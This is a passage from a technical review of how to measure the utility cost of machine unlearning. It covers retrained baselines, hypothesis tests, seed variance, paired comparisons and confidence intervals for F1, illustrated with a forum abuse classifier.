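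The baseline also depends on which data are left out of retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish untraining from unlearning and use a different reference for each. For untraining, the reference is a model retrained without the forget set. For unlearning a behaviour, it is a model retrained without *every* training example of that behaviour, even if the forget set contains only a few. Suppose the forget set holds 200 of 1,500 such examples, and F1 is 0.80 after retraining without the 200 but 0.76 after retraining without all 1,500. An unlearned model that scores 0.76 has a gap of 0.04 from the first reference and no gap from the second. The second reference is often unavailable because the full set of examples may be unknown.

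### Whether to retune for the smaller data set

Most studies appear to retrain with the same settings as the original model, as *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) does. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) instead searches, for each case, for the number of epochs and learning rate that give the retrained model the highest validation accuracy.

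The choice of learning rate can determine whether removing data appears to help or hurt a model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small language model on a collection of web text and on a version with more of its duplicates removed. The fuller collection gave better results at one learning rate, but the reduced collection did better at a slightly higher one. They conclude that hyperparameters should be tuned separately for each data set before comparing their best results, because that is how developers train their final models.

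The table shows that retuning would raise the F1 score of the forum's retrained model from 0.77 to 0.79. The original model scores 0.80 and the unlearned one 0.76.

| Retrained model | F1 | Removal effect | Gap to retraining | Before–after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Retuned recipe | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Retuning moves 0.02 of the F1 loss from the removal effect to the gap. With the old recipe, the gap is the difference in F1 between the unlearned model and the one the operator's existing script would have produced without the deleted posts. Retuning changes the gap to a measure of how much F1 the operator loses by unlearning instead of retuning the recipe and retraining.

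The formal definition permits either reusing the original hyperparameters or searching for new ones, because the learning algorithm A can include the hyperparameter search. If it does, the original model must come from the same search over the full data. Otherwise a carefully tuned retrained model may beat a carelessly tuned original, making the deleted data look harmful when they were not. For a deletion of 2% spread evenly over the data, reusing the original hyperparameters is probably good enough. After a large or biased deletion, the F1 gaps under both choices are worth reporting.

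Researchers also tune the unlearning method, which can make the gap look smaller than an operator could achieve. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* describes a grid search that brings each method close to the retrained model's accuracy. For one method the grid has 432 combinations. Its developers concede that such tuning might be difficult in practice, and an operator who has no retrained model cannot do it. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) uses a rule that an operator could follow. It picks the setting with the lowest accuracy on the forget set among those that keep accuracy on the retain set above 90% overall and above 70% in the affected class. A gap measured after this kind of tuning better predicts what happens in deployment, although minimizing accuracy on the forget set may push it below the retrained model's.

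### When valid retraining fails the test

Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, show how much the retraining settings can matter. They trained a small convolutional network on 90% of CIFAR-10's training images, for ten epochs with a batch size of 128, and chose ten random images to forget. The reference was a network retrained without those images under the same settings. They compared it with networks produced by four simple unlearning methods and with two other networks retrained from scratch on the retain set, one for only five epochs and the other with a batch size of 256. Both of these retrained variants had forgotten the ten images perfectly, since neither was trained on them.

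For each procedure they produced 5,000 models and split them into ten groups of 500 so they could repeat every test ten times. A *two-sample test* checks for any difference between two distributions. It computes a distance between two groups of model outputs, then shuffles the group labels many times and recomputes the distance each time. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same.

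Ribero and colleagues tried several distances. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between the groups' averages over a family of smooth functions. DrMMD and KALE are based on the ratio of the two distributions. The *hockey-stick divergence* corresponds directly to the definition of approximate unlearning:

HS(P, Q) = max over sets R of [P(R) − e^ε × Q(R)]

It is zero exactly when no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely under P as under Q. If this also holds with P and Q exchanged, the method meets the definition with δ = 0.

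The *three-sample test* adds the original model. Its null hypothesis is

MMD(unlearned, retrained) ≤ MMD(unlearned, original),

so it rejects when the unlearned models are significantly closer to the original ones. The table gives the share of repetitions in which each test rejected.

| Compared with standard retraining | MMD, DrMMD and hockey-stick, ε = 0 | KALE, ε = 0 | Hockey-stick, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample |
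|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pruning | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Random labels | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retraining for five epochs | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Retraining with batch size 256 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

With ε = 0, three of the four two-sample tests rejected everything, including both valid retrainings. With a small difference allowed (ε = 0.1), the hockey-stick test still rejected the five-epoch retraining every time, but it rejected pruning and dampening only once in ten repetitions. Two methods that started from a model trained on the ten images therefore looked better than a retraining that had never used them. Under the three-sample test, the retraining looked better.

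A rejection in the two-sample test therefore shows that a procedure differs from one particular recipe for retraining, not that any influence of the forget set remains. A failure to reject shows even less, because the test may lack power. KALE's low rejection rates are an example, and Ribero and colleagues suggest that this distance was hard to estimate here.

A rejection in the three-sample test is evidence that the unlearned model still resembles the original more than the retrained one. Passing is weaker evidence of success, because the null hypothesis already assumes success and having too few samples makes passing easier. A model that is slightly closer to the retrained model than to the original also passes, even if it is far from both. The results can't be used to rank the four methods, because Ribero and colleagues used simplified versions and didn't optimise their settings.

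They also describe a possibly better null hypothesis, that the unlearned model has the same distribution as some model retrained on the retain set, under any training procedure. Nobody yet has a practical test for this. It would also be too generous for judging utility, because a model trained for one step would count as a retrained baseline.

### The same comparison with F1

These tests compare distributions of model outputs, so their rejection rates don't measure how well a model classifies. A parallel study could compute each model's F1 on a fixed test set and compare the 500 scores in one group with the 500 in the other. This would show whether unlearning lowers F1 on average and whether it makes the scores more variable. Even if the scores matched, the models might behave differently. For example, every model in both groups could catch 40 of the forum's 50 abusive posts and raise ten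 false alarms, but the ten posts missed by one group could differ from the ten missed by the other. Every F1 score would be 0.80, and a test on the outputs could still separate the groups easily.

The three-sample idea does not carry over to F1. Suppose the original model scores 0.80 and the retrained one 0.77. An unlearned model that scores 0.60 is nearer to the retrained score (by 0.17) than to the original (by 0.20), so it would pass despite a severe loss. One that scores 0.79 is nearer to the original, so it would fail despite losing only 0.01. For utility, the size and direction of the gap from the retrained score matter more than which score is nearer.

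It helps to retrain under two or three recipes that the operator would have accepted and report the F1 gap to each. If the unlearned model scores 0.76 and the retrained models average 0.77, 0.78 and 0.79 under the different recipes, unlearning lowers F1 by 0.01 to 0.03. If the averages are 0.74, 0.76 and 0.78, even the sign of the gap depends on the recipe.

### When retraining is an impossible target

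Some methods cannot be relied on to match the retrained model however well an engineer tunes them. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, define *retrain equivalence* through predictions on m test points:

(1/m) Σ ‖prediction of unlearned model − prediction of retrained model‖² ≤ ε

Here ε is a tolerance for the distance between predictions and is unrelated to the ε in approximate unlearning. The result concerns *local* methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent, the reverse training described earlier but without repair on the retain set. The result does not cover methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training or have formal certificates.

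The proof uses linear regression with more parameters than the data can determine. Two models train on the same two data sets, one in the order A then B and the other in the order B then A. They end up with slightly different parameters. Both then undergo the same gradient ascent on k forget examples, whose inputs form the matrix X, with step size η. Each step adds a term that depends on the forget examples' labels, but this term is identical for both models and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference Δ between their parameters after t steps is therefore

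Δ(t) = (I + M)^t Δ(0), where M = (2η/k) XᵀX.

In the directions spanned by the forget examples, M has only positive eigenvalues, so the difference between the two models grows exponentially. With an eigenvalue of 0.1, an initial difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps. If both models were within ε of the same retrained model, they would be within 4ε of each other, so once they are further apart than that, at least one has failed to come within ε of the retrained model.

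This argument uses one retrained model for both histories. If the order of the stages is part of the recipe, each history may have its own retrained model. The conclusion still holds in the linear setting, because the distance between two fixed retrained models stays constant while the unlearned models move apart without limit. But it may then take more unlearning steps for the conclusion to hold, and Yu and colleagues note that long runs of gradient ascent tend to ruin a model anyway.

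Their experiments therefore use short runs. They fine-tuned five language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages, covering general instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set, and their stage came first, second, third or last. The other three stages kept the same order, so retraining without the refusals would follow the same recipe in all four cases. Each model then underwent one epoch of unlearning with gradient ascent or one of two refinements of it. The table gives the drop in accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems after gradient ascent, in percentage points.

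| Position of the forget set in training | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| First | −12.1 | −5.9 |
| Second | −19.3 | 7.5 |
| Third | −18.7 | 22.5 |
| Last | −36.2 | −0.7 |

The same method on the same data lowered the score of one version of the Qwen model by 22.5 points and raised another's by 5.9. Forgetting also depended on the order. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, it was slowest when the refusals came last. Most of these results come from single runs because of the cost of training, but order also mattered in four repetitions with the smallest Qwen model.

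A report of a utility gap should therefore state the order of the training stages, because a gap measured for one history may not hold for another. A local method does not necessarily lose utility, since retrain equivalence is about predictions, and two models with different predictions can have the same F1. Yu and colleagues also did not train the retrained reference in these experiments, so the table shows changes from the original models. If the four original models started from different accuracies, the utility gaps could differ less than these changes.

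The result also does not cover a classifier trained in a single stage on shuffled data, such as the forum's, or unlearning that ends with repair on the retain set. For staged training, Yu and colleagues conclude that a method can have at most two of three properties: retrain equivalence, reliance on the forget set alone, and independence from the training history.

### When retraining is unaffordable

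Carefully evaluating an unlearning method can take far more compute than the retraining the method is meant to avoid. Triantafillou and colleagues warn that needing a separate evaluation for every application would defeat the purpose of approximate unlearning. They suggest evaluating a method thoroughly once and then reusing it. Reuse requires evidence that the method behaves similarly on new forget sets and new data.

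A sound way to reduce computation is to retrain a few times and compare every method with the same retrained models. Triantafillou and colleagues compared three designs in their analysis of the NeurIPS competition. The full design trained 1,024 new original models and 1,024 new retrained models for each of 20 repetitions. The second trained each set once and reused it throughout, which gave similar forgetting scores and the same ranking of methods. The third also started all unlearning from a single original model, which underestimated one leading method.

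These results concern forgetting, but the same reasoning applies to F1. Sharing references avoids the unequal baselines that complicated Guo and Cao's comparison, but it also means that all methods share the same error. If the retrained average is 0.01 too high by chance, every signed gap is 0.01 too large. This doesn't affect the ranking by signed gap, but it can change the ranking by absolute gap. For example, if the true retrained average is 0.77, a method that scores 0.76 is closer to it than one that scores 0.79, but if the average is measured as 0.78, the method that scores 0.79 appears closer.

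The operator can run the whole comparison on a smaller classifier. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of different sizes on ten data sets. The choice of data generally had highly correlated effects on small and large models, even when the small model used 175 times less compute. With 370 times less compute, the correlation weakened on two of six test sets. Wang and colleagues found that a very low learning rate makes small models much more reliable for ranking data sets. Across 23 data sets, the rank correlation between a small model and a tuned larger one rose above 0.95.

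Both studies measured loss, not F1, and a high correlation means only that effects rank similarly across model sizes, not that they are equally large. Suppose removing the data lowers the small model's F1 by 0.03, and the full-size model's F1 falls by 0.04 after unlearning. Subtracting gives an estimated gap of 0.01, which is correct only if removal would also lower the large model's F1 by 0.03. Larger models may memorise more rare examples and so lose more when those examples are removed. The data sets in these studies also differed from each other far more than a training set changes after a typical deletion request.

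*Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) trains a fresh model on the retain set for a few epochs and uses it to guide unlearning. More epochs bring the result closer to full retraining but take longer. A partially retrained model is a poor baseline for utility because its F1 will usually be lower than a fully retrained model's, which makes the utility cost of unlearning look smaller than it is, or even negative.

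Some checks don't require a retrained model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that the retrained model is often unknown or impossible to audit, and proposes a criterion based only on a model's outputs. *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the forget set in half and measures the statistical dependence between the model's internal responses to the two halves. Training on examples together tends to leave such a dependence. The method needs only small reference sets of retained and unseen examples.

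One proposed test of forgetting sorted groups of 2,000 images into used and unused with an F1 of 0.99, using a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data forgotten. This F1 measures how well the test sorts the groups, not the classifier's utility. Such tests measure forgetting, so they cannot replace the retrained model's score in calculating a utility gap. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) suggests using the unlearned model's similarity to the original as a stand-in, but calls reliable evaluation without a retrained model an open challenge.

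**Bounds.** A certified method comes with a limit on its distance from the retrained distribution, but as the earlier example showed, the resulting limit on F1 can be very loose. A simpler bound follows from the identity that links the three differences:

Gap to retraining = before–after change − removal effect

If removing the data would not have improved the classifier, the removal effect is zero or positive, and the gap is at most the before–after change. If the F1 of a forum's classifier falls by 0.01 after a privacy deletion, for example, retraining would then gain at most 0.01. This bound needs no further computation, but the operator cannot check the assumption behind it without retraining. The assumption fails in a clean-up, where removal should raise F1.

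**The before–after change alone.** If none of these options is available, operators can still report the before–after change, provided they label it as such and state that no retrained model was available. This figure combines the removal effect with the gap to retraining.

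## How many runs, and of what

Suppose the forum's operator reports that unlearning lowered F1 from 0.80 to 0.76. If the operator had trained the original model with different random numbers, the loss might have been 0.02 or 0.06. Another group of departing users could also have changed it, as could another sample of test posts. A reported loss can vary for at least five reasons:

| Source of variation | What it changes | How to average over it |
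|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The original model | Train several original models |
| Unlearning seed | The run of the unlearning method | Unlearn several times from each original model |
| Choice of forget set | The data removed | Repeat with other forget sets |
| Retraining seed | The retrained model | Retrain several times |
| Finite test set | The examples used for scoring | Collect more test examples |

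Averaging over one source of variation doesn't reduce the variation from the others. A thousand unlearning runs from one original model only show what happens to that model. This may be all the operator needs, because the forum has only one deployed classifier. But a researcher who says that a method lowers F1 by 0.04 is also making a claim about other people's models, and has to train more than one original model to support it.

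### Training seeds and unlearning seeds

Lanyon and colleagues use a standard variance formula to separate the first two sources. Suppose a researcher trains I original models and runs the unlearning method J times on each. The score of run j from model i is

Z_ij = μ + a_i + b_ij.

Here μ is the average over all possible seeds, a_i is the amount by which model i's own average differs from μ, and b_ij is the remaining difference for that particular run. Call the variance of a_i σ²train and the average variance of b_ij σ²unlearn. Averaging the J runs from one model divides the second variance by J but leaves a_i as it was. Averaging over I independent models then divides everything by I:

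Variance of the mean score = (σ²train + σ²unlearn / J) / I.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured mean and μ. The variance cannot fall below σ²train / I, however large J is. The formula holds for any score that can be computed from a finished model, including every version of F1.

To estimate the two variances, Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and 75 on CIFAR-20, which sorts the same images into 20 broader classes. They then ran each unlearning method ten times on each of these original models for each of five forgotten classes per data set. The table gives their average variances for retain accuracy in squared percentage points. Retain accuracy is measured here on test images, so it equals micro F1. The last two columns show the formula's results for two ways of making ten unlearning runs.

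| Method | σ²train | σ²unlearn | Standard error, 1 model × 10 runs | Standard error, 10 models × 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective synaptic dampening, original code | 120.0 | 40.4 | 11.1 | 4.0 |
| Selective synaptic dampening, corrected code | 93.0 | 0 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| Loss-free dampening, original code | 10.8 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Loss-free dampening, corrected code | 0.06 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
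| Bad Teacher | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| UNSIR | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Random labels | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Loss-free dampening is a variant of selective synaptic dampening. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set, and UNSIR damages the model with noise before repairing it.

For the original dampening code, ten runs from a single model give a standard error of about 11 points, while one run from each of ten models reduces it to 4. Many papers use several runs from a single model. Lanyon and colleagues cite studies with one training seed and three, five or ten unlearning seeds.

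Dampening should square each example's gradient before averaging, but the original code averaged the gradients within each batch first, so the result depended on how the unlearning seed had shuffled the images. With the error fixed, the method is deterministic, and ten runs from one model give the same score. That agreement doesn't show that the method is reliable, because the score still has a standard deviation of 9.6 points across original models. For the loss-free variant, the same correction removed nearly all the variation, so most of the apparent instability came from the code.

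Lanyon and colleagues calculate that, for each of the last four methods in the table, one or two training seeds are enough on average to get a 95% confidence interval one point wide, with up to five unlearning runs per seed. The original dampening code would need 1,973 training seeds. Training that many models is impractical, and a method this erratic is better described by the range of its results than by a precise mean.

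These averages also hide large differences between forgotten classes. The variance of 120.0 is an average over ten combinations of data set and class, and the standard deviation across them is 195.2, so a few combinations must account for most of it. When the researchers removed only a subclass of one of CIFAR-20's broader classes, the corrected dampening code had a training variance of 0.6 instead of 93.0. Variances from one task are therefore a poor guide to how many seeds another task needs.

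Lanyon and colleagues conclude that training seeds generally matter more than unlearning seeds. For retain accuracy, the table supports this only for some methods. With UNSIR and random labels, the unlearning seed contributes more variation, although both contributions are tiny. They also saw large differences between training seeds in smaller experiments on search ranking and on a language model with about a billion parameters. Training that language model took roughly ten minutes, so training time does not always justify using only one training seed.

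### The seeds in the NeurIPS competition

Lanyon and colleagues say that the experiments in the paper on the 2023 NeurIPS competition use single training seeds. This is true of the contest itself, in which all runs of an entry started from one original model, but not of the main experiments that Triantafillou and colleagues ran for the paper afterwards, which used new original models for each repetition. They call this the most statistically correct design and say that practical constraints forced the contest to use a simpler one.

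The variance formula helps explain why the simpler design underestimated one leading method. That method is described as the most deterministic because it adds no explicit noise, and repeated runs of such a method from the same model add little information.

They also report that retain and test accuracy varied less between repetitions than the forgetting score did. This suggests that the average accuracies are fairly stable, but each repetition averages over many models, so accuracy could still have varied a good deal between individual models.

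### Splitting a computing budget

Training a model usually takes much longer than unlearning, so a few extra unlearning runs per model can be worth their cost. Let c_train be the cost of training one original model and c_unlearn the cost of one unlearning run with its scoring. A budget C pays for I = C / (c_train + J·c_unlearn) models. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

Variance × C = c_train·σ²train + c_unlearn·σ²unlearn + J·c_unlearn·σ²train + c_train·σ²unlearn / J.

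Only the last two terms depend on J. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

J = √[(σ²unlearn / σ²train) × (c_train / c_unlearn)].

For the original dampening code, Lanyon and colleagues list average times of 982 seconds for training and 12 for unlearning. The formula gives J = 5.2, which they would round up to 6. The table shows what could be done in 100,000 seconds.

| Unlearning runs per model | Original models | Standard error (points) |
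|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.27 |
| 6 | 94 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 90 | 1.17 |
| 8,251 | 1 | 10.95 |

The exact value of J hardly matters as long as most of the budget goes to training models. Scoring time can change the best J, though. Lanyon and colleagues mention that computing the metrics takes 180 seconds, which the 12-second figure evidently excludes. Including it lowers the best J to 1.3, which makes one or two runs per model about equally good.

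A researcher seldom knows the variances beforehand and has to estimate them from a pilot. Suppose the forum's operator trains four original models, unlearns twice from each and gets these F1 scores:

| Original model | First run | Second run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Two scores that differ by 0.02 have a sample variance of 0.0002, which estimates σ²unlearn. The four means have a variance of 0.0006. This estimates σ²train + σ²unlearn/2, so σ²train is about 0.0005. If training takes ten times as much compute as unlearning, the best J is √(0.4 × 10), or 2.

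The standard error of the overall mean is √(0.0006/4), or 0.012. Treating the eight scores as independent would give 0.009, which is too small because runs from the same model resemble each other. For a 95% interval of total width W, the number of models needed is about

I = (2 × 1.96 / W)² × (σ²train + σ²unlearn / J).

An interval 0.04 wide requires six models, and one 0.02 wide requires 24. Four models give only a rough estimate of the variance, so the operator should repeat the calculation as more results come in.

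### Two benchmarks with ten seeds

In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) compared 18 unlearning methods on five image data sets, using ten training seeds throughout. They trained an original model and a retrained model with each seed. The forget set was always the same random 10% of the training data, so the results average over training seeds but not over forget sets.

Cadet and colleagues' accuracy tables give only the means of the ten runs. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, the retrained models averaged a test accuracy of 0.55, models fine-tuned on the retain set 0.54, and models from a method called masked small gradients 0.38. Without a measure of spread, a reader can't tell whether the 0.01 difference between retraining and fine-tuning is noise. It is also unclear whether all ten models lost about 0.17 with masked small gradients or a few lost much more. Cadet and colleagues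 warn that results can vary across seeds even with identical settings and data, but their evidence for this concerns membership inference attacks.

In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) report the spread as well. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT) to recognise 105 celebrities, again with ten training seeds. In one scenario they removed all photographs of one person, for five people in turn. In the other they removed a random 0.1% of the training images. The table gives selected test accuracies as mean ± standard deviation, excluding the removed person in the first scenario. The paper subtracts in the other direction, so the signs in the last column are reversed here.

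| Model, data removed and method | Retrained | Unlearned | Gap to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random images, dampening | 97.69 ± 0.22 | 17.73 ± 23.72 | 79.97 ± 23.79 |
| ResNet-18, random images, fine-tuning | 97.69 ± 0.22 | 95.09 ± 15.30 | 2.60 ± 15.25 |
| ResNet-18, one person, fine-tuning | 97.41 ± 0.12 | 99.94 ± 0.07 | −2.52 ± 0.11 |
| ViT, one person, dampening | 99.78 ± 0.03 | 97.38 ± 1.00 | 2.40 ± 0.99 |

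In the first row, the retrained models contribute almost none of the total variance (0.05, compared with 563 for the unlearned models). In the third row, the unlearned models are so stable that the retrained models contribute about three-quarters of the total variance.

This affects how many times to retrain. With I original and R retrained models, and no correlation between the two groups, the variance of the measured gap is

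σ²unlearned / I + σ²retrained / R,

where σ²unlearned includes variation from both training and unlearning. If training and retraining cost the same and unlearning is cheap, the best ratio of I to R equals the ratio of the two standard deviations. For the first row that is more than 100 original models for each retrained one, and for the third row about seven for every twelve.

In the second row, the ten runs have a mean accuracy of 95.09% and a standard deviation of 15.30. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, this is possible only if one run fell to about 52% and the other nine averaged about 99.9%. Nine of the fine-tuned models were roughly two points better than retraining and one was about 46 points worse, so the mean gap of 2.60 describes none of them. Listing all ten scores would have made this obvious.

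These rare collapses are easy to miss. If a method fails on one original model in ten, there is a 59% chance of seeing no failures with five training seeds, and a 35% chance with ten. It takes 29 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Benchmarks also treat failures differently. Andreou and colleagues include the collapsed run in the average, whereas Cadet and colleagues count a method as failed unless it produces a usable model from all ten originals.

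Andreou and colleagues used one unlearning seed per training seed and, in the random scenario, drew a new forget set each time. This is an efficient way to estimate an overall mean, but it mixes the sources of variation, so the collapse could have come from the original model, the images removed or the unlearning run. Separating these causes would require testing several forget sets on the same original model, and several unlearning seeds on the same forget set.

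Very small forget sets add sampling noise. The average forget accuracies in the random scenario are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests ten forget sets of 18 images each. The retrained ResNet-18 models averaged 88.33% forget accuracy, with a standard deviation of 8.47 points. Drawing 18 images at random would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 7.6 points.

### Paired comparisons

Some of this variation cancels if the researcher compares models that share it. An unlearned model inherits many strengths and weaknesses from its original, so the two scores tend to rise and fall together. Suppose five training seeds give these F1 scores on the forum's test set:

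| Training seed | Original | Unlearned | Before–after change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.04 |

The mean change is 0.04. Treating the two columns of scores as unrelated gives it a standard error of 0.009. Taking the difference within each row first and then measuring the spread of the five differences gives 0.003. The reason is the covariance term in

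Var(A − U) = Var(A) + Var(U) − 2·Cov(A, U).

The same approach works for comparing two unlearning methods. The researcher runs both on the same original models, with the same forget set and test examples, and averages the differences between their scores. This requires no extra training. Cross-validation studies similarly compare classifiers on the same portions of the data. For example, *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection* calculates differences in macro F1 fold by fold before testing them.

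Pairing is less reliable for the gap to retraining. The original and retrained models may start from the same weights if they share a seed, but the retain set is smaller, so they soon see different batches. In the experiments by Andreou and colleagues, removing one person from the ResNet-18 by dampening gave unlearned accuracies with a standard deviation of 7.41 points. The standard deviation of the gap to the retrained models was 7.43 points, so pairing did not reduce the variation. Pairing helped slightly for Bad Teacher on the vision transformer with random images, where the standard deviation fell from 0.62 to 0.52 points.

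Using the same forget set for the unlearned and retrained models matters more. If some groups of users are more valuable to the classifier than others, removing them will lower the F1 of both models. Comparing an unlearned model for one group with a retrained model for another would attribute part of the difference between the groups to the unlearning method.

### The error from a finite test set

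Even if training involved no chance, a score would depend on which examples were in the test set. If a model is right 90% of the time and is tested on 1,000 randomly chosen examples, its measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points.

F1 is not a simple proportion, because its denominator also depends on the model's predictions. A linear approximation known as the delta method gives a workable formula for one class. With E = FP + FN,

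Standard error of F1 ≈ 2√[TP·E·(TP + E)] / (2TP + E)².

The forum's original model has 40 true positives and 20 errors, so its F1 of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.044. The standard error of its accuracy is only 0.004. F1 excludes the 940 true negatives, so it depends on only 60 of the 1,000 test posts. To reduce the standard error of F1 to 0.01, the operator would need about 19,000 test posts with the same share of abuse.

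Confidence intervals are harder to calculate for F1 scores averaged over classes, because one mistake can lower the F1 of two classes. *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) uses the delta method to derive intervals for both averages. When micro F1 equals accuracy, the simple interval formula for accuracy is enough.

The common alternative is the bootstrap. The analyst draws 1,000 posts from the test set at random, with replacement, so that some posts appear more than once and others not at all, then computes F1 on this sample. After a few thousand repetitions, the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these F1 scores is an approximate 95% interval.

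Both approaches are in regular use. *Automated RECIST tumor response classification through prompt-guided large language models* uses 3,000 bootstrap samples of medical reports to get intervals for F1. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* uses the formula of Takahashi and colleagues for F1 and the bootstrap for its other scores. The bootstrap adapts more easily to unusual data. For example, if a few users wrote many of the test posts, the operator can resample users instead of posts. But neither approach is reliable with only a few positive examples.

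Pairing helps here too. Suppose an unlearned model misses three more abusive posts than the original and otherwise makes the same predictions. F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.763, a loss of 0.037. Combining the two models' separate standard errors gives a standard error of 0.065 for this loss, which would make it look like noise. But both models classify the same posts and differ on only three of them, so the standard error of the paired difference is 0.021. A bootstrap reproduces this figure if the analyst scores both models on each resampled test set and records the difference in F1.

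That is still much larger than the 0.003 that the five training seeds gave in the earlier example. If all five unlearned models misclassify mostly the same posts, training another five would hardly improve the estimate, and the operator would do better to label more test posts. Averaging over seeds doesn't remove the test-set error in large benchmarks either. UTKFace, the face data set used by Cadet and colleagues, has 4,741 test images. At an accuracy of 76%, the choice of images alone gives each model's score a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, and the models from all ten seeds are tested on the same images.

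### Averaging F1 or pooling the counts

An analyst can get a single F1 from several runs by averaging the F1 scores, by averaging precision and recall and computing F1 from those, or by adding up the true positives, false positives and false negatives and computing F1 once. Raschka, in *How can the F1-score help with dealing with class imbalance?*, also lists three ways to do this for cross-validation, in which each portion of the data (a fold) serves once as the test set. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found that papers and software packages use incompatible methods, usually without discussing the choice.

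The difference can be large when positive examples are rare. Suppose one fold has nine abusive posts, and the model catches eight of them with one false alarm. Another fold has a single abusive post, which the model misses.

| | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Fold 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of the two F1 scores | | | | 0.44 |
| F1 from pooled counts | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.84 |

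The mean of 0.44 gives one missed post as much weight as all nine in the other fold. Pooling is better here because the folds are parts of one data set and the posts fell into them by chance.

Unlike folds, runs with different seeds call for averaging the F1 scores rather than pooling the counts. Suppose the unlearned model from one seed catches 40 of the forum's 50 abusive posts with ten false alarms, and the model from another seed flags nothing. Their F1 scores are 0.80 and 0, with a mean of 0.40. Pooling the counts gives 80/150, or 0.53, which would be the F1 of a forum that chose one of the two models at random for every post. A real forum deploys one model, so the mean of the separate scores is the right estimate of the F1 it can expect. In a study with both folds and seeds, the analyst can pool the folds within each seed and then average over the seeds.

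### Standard deviation or standard error

Tables often give a result such as 0.76 ± 0.02 without explaining the second number. It may be the standard deviation, which measures how much individual runs differ, or the standard error, which measures how precisely the runs estimate the mean. The standard error of n independent runs is the standard deviation divided by √n. The table shows how the two are related and how far a 95% interval extends on each side of the mean if the scores are roughly normally distributed.

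| Runs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 × SD | mean ± 2.48 × SD |
| 5 | 0.45 × SD | mean ± 1.24 × SD |
| 10 | 0.32 × SD | mean ± 0.72 × SD |
| 20 | 0.22 × SD | mean ± 0.47 × SD |

If 0.02 is the standard deviation of five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean F1 extends 0.025 either way. If it is the standard error, the interval extends 0.056 either way. A reader who guesses wrong will misjudge the precision by a factor of more than two.

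An operator who will unlearn only once should look at the standard deviation, because the result will be a single draw from that spread, and training more models does not make the spread smaller. A researcher comparing the average losses of two methods needs the standard error, preferably that of the paired differences. In the experiments by Andreou and colleagues, fine-tuning on random images had a mean gap of 2.60 points with a standard deviation of 15.25. The standard error is 4.8, so the data do not establish that the average gap is positive.

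The ± sign can also describe variation across something other than runs. In the variance tables of Lanyon and colleagues, it gives the standard deviation across forgotten classes and data sets. *Robustness of nutrient-based NOVA food classification under profile-separated nested validation* reports 95% intervals from 15 folds and cautions that these describe variation within the repeated experiment, not uncertainty about an outside population. *Robustness of AI Models to Synthetic Data in Color Image Classification* similarly notes that a standard error from 20 runs applies only to the fixed data used in those runs. An operator estimating how a classifier will do on next month's posts also has to add the test-set error and assume that those posts will resemble the ones already labelled.

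## When utility can be called preserved

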